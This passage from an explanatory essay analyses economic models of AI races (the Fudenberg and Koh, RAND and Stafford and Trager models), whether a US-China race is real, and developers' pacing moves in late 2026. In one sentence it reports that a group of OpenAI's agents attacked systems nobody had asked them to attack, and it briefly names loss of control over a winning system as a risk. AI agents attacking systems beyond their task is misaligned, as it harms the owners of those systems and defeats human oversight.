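| *c* = 40 | 60 | 20 | 44 | −4 |

When *c* is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, even though both would get 60 if they held back and only 50 if they both accelerated. When *c* is 40, neither wants to accelerate first, but each would follow if the other did. Holding back is then a country's best choice only if it is more than 60 percent sure that its rival will too, which is why Abraham and colleagues stress verification.

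High risk never eliminates acceleration in this model, though it can in Fudenberg and Koh's. This is because one accelerating country imposes the whole cost on both, so the second does not reduce that cost by holding back. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption might be wrong. If a second accelerating country added more than 24 to the cost, each country would keep to the baseline even if its rival accelerated.

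The difference between *A* and *B* matters just as much. If followers keep catching up within months, as they did with released models up to 2026, the difference may be small, leaving little reason to race. If the first country could gain a decisive economic advantage, the difference might be enormous.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose their pace repeatedly until AGI arrives, with each threatening to accelerate for good if the other does. Suppose the countries do equally well at either pace until then. A country that breaks away benefits from its extra speed only if AGI arrives in that round, before its rival responds. If the chance of that is 10 percent, its expected gain falls from 24 to 2.4, and a shared loss of 10 is more than enough to deter it. If the chance is 50 percent, the gain is 12 and the same loss is too small to deter it. Restraint therefore becomes harder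 to sustain as AGI gets closer, unless the countries also learn to detect and answer a breakaway faster.

### Technology in exchange for restraint

A leader might also persuade a follower to leave the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models two states that make discoveries at random. Research sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states, and any discovery might win the race. In the deal the paper studies, the follower stops its research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same.

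Both states can gain from this deal. The follower gets new technology without paying for it, the leader is sure to win, and only one state causes accidents. If either breaks the deal, they race.

Sometimes the deal works only when the gap between leader and follower is neither too small nor too large. In one example, it works when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the leader is only one ahead, the follower would rather try to overtake it, and if the leader is three or more ahead, it fears the follower too little to share anything. Higher stakes can help because they give even a comfortable leader a reason to avoid a race. When Stafford and Trager make losing less harmful, the deal fails at every gap.

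Paying the follower money can fail because the leader cannot commit to keep paying. The leader's advantage grows until it can safely stop. Sharing technology avoids this problem by keeping the follower close enough to resume the race.

The deal can also hold despite some cheating. A follower that does research in secret risks causing an accident that exposes it, a risk that may not be worth taking if victory is a long way off. If the follower can't see what the leader has discovered, the leader can hand something over on a fixed schedule.

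Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first proposed simply to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Other countries, several of which could have built a bomb within about a decade, objected to giving up that option for nothing. The final treaty promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people expected in the early 1960s.

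It is hard to tell how much the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons, because American and Soviet protection also reduced allies' need for their own. Some studies have found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue a bomb, though one of these studies also found that joining the treaty made countries less likely to do so. AI may be an even harder case, because the same model can help design both medicines and weapons.

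More importantly for safety, the deal removes the follower but doesn't slow the leader. That would help if most of the danger came from having many developers. If the danger came from how fast the leader advanced, the two states would need a second agreement to limit the leader, and the follower could do little to enforce it beyond threatening to race.

### Whether the race is real

Models of an AI race assume that the players know they are in a race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that the United States and China are in one. AI development has little of the secrecy that surrounded early nuclear weapons, they argue, and China doesn't appear set on reaching superintelligence first. The American government has allowed some sales of advanced chips to China, which a government determined to win above all else would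 be unlikely to do. Much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies, which benefit from policies that assume there is one.

In RAND's second game, each country accelerates only if it expects the other to, so the United States could start a race just by announcing that one is under way. President Trump wrote that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" China's leaders may take this as a statement of intent, even if American policy is less consistent.

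The paper's title refers to three dangers: the United States could lose the race, the race could lead to war, or people could lose control of the winning system. Only the third is new. A government that considers only the first two may accept a large risk of losing control to avoid defeat. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, its enmity is close to 1. If its enmity were above 1, a case their model leaves out, it would prefer a disaster to its rival's success.

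Some supporters of racing answer that a country with a comfortable lead can give up part of it for safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader does this when the risk is high enough. Rendall and colleagues reply that the United States would first have to gain the lead without provoking an attack, and would then have to want to use it for safety. They argue that the present administration has shown little sign of wanting to do so.

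Their most practical proposal is to share safety research, which requires no treaty. No country gains if a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, shared safety research would raise *g* and so make pacing easier to sustain. Unless it also changed the payoffs, it would help less in RAND's first game, where each country already knows that acceleration is dangerous and accelerates anyway.

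### What developers have done since September 2026

Employees of the leading companies raised the issue first. By July 2026, 1,171 of them had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement arguing that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. By mid-September, the statement had 1,386 signatures.

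Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took up the call that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators with employee-level access inside each company, common standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

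Fudenberg and Koh recommend something close to this kind of evaluator for shortening the lag, and name METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as a possible example. But evaluators shorten the lag only if their findings reach rivals. An evaluator that reports accidents to the public but keeps a company's progress confidential would improve safety in other ways, but competitors would remain as unsure of each other as before.

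The heads of the main rivals supported Amodei within days. According to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed in the right direction. Elon Musk agreed too, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he also said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. That could make matters worse, because if companies kept up their research but delayed their releases, the lag between the two would grow, and each company would have more reason to suspect the others of racing in secret.

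There were also signs of cooperation behind the scenes. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that, according to an OpenAI executive, the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks. On 29 September, six American companies signed a set of voluntary safety commitments at the White House: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

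Officials and companies added deadlines on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to aim for a review by independent board members by the end of January. These measures could make a company's conduct easier to check, but none of them limits how fast it may develop AI.

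The clearest case of a developer slowing down came on 30 November. Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). He said that no accident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if security had not improved enough. More than a hundred employees were moving to safety and related work, joining dozens who had already moved. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far superintelligence could surpass people.

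Anthropic's delay resembles the behaviour of Fudenberg and Koh's leader, which waits for safety to catch up. The sacrifice is also fairly small. The typical top AI model has recently kept its place for about seven weeks, so a six-week delay could mean Anthropic misses roughly one turn in the lead, and UA.News notes that smaller-scale research continued. The delay shows that a company under commercial pressure will sometimes slow down alone, but not yet that rivals will do the same, which is harder to achieve in the economic models.

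No Chinese developer signed the accord. The best downloadable Chinese model is only about three months behind, so American companies could lose their lead if they paused for much longer than that. Chinese developers might slow down too, since some of their progress comes from copying, but American companies can't count on it. Amodei's third step may therefore limit how far the second can go.

### Whether pacing protects the companies that call for it

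Critics suspect that the largest companies want safety rules to keep competitors out. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among those who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. In *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, Chen (2026) similarly argues that large companies can absorb compliance costs that smaller ones can't. If audits cost £20 million a year, a company with £20 billion in sales would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while one with £40 million would spend 50%.

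Fudenberg and Koh's model can't be used to test the suspicion that developers support a slowdown for profit, because two of its assumptions rule out that motive. Development costs nothing in the model, and each firm gains more from its own progress than it loses from its rival's. Two such firms have no reason to slow down together unless there is real danger. Real developers spend tens of billions of dollars to keep up with one another, so they could profit from an agreed slowdown by spending less, even if AI were perfectly safe. Chief executives' support for a slowdown is therefore weak evidence that the danger is high.

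A company can profit from a safety rule that the public needs, so its profit is only weak evidence that the danger is low. The design of the rule matters more than the motives of its supporters. A speed limit that applies only to the most capable models would restrain the leaders and let smaller companies catch up, while a costly licence for every developer would hold smaller companies back and protect the leaders. An agreement among the leaders alone would be hard to distinguish from a cartel, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination raise legal difficulties and need government support. A government could let companies agree on a maximum speed of development but still forbid them to agree on prices or on whom to supply with chips.
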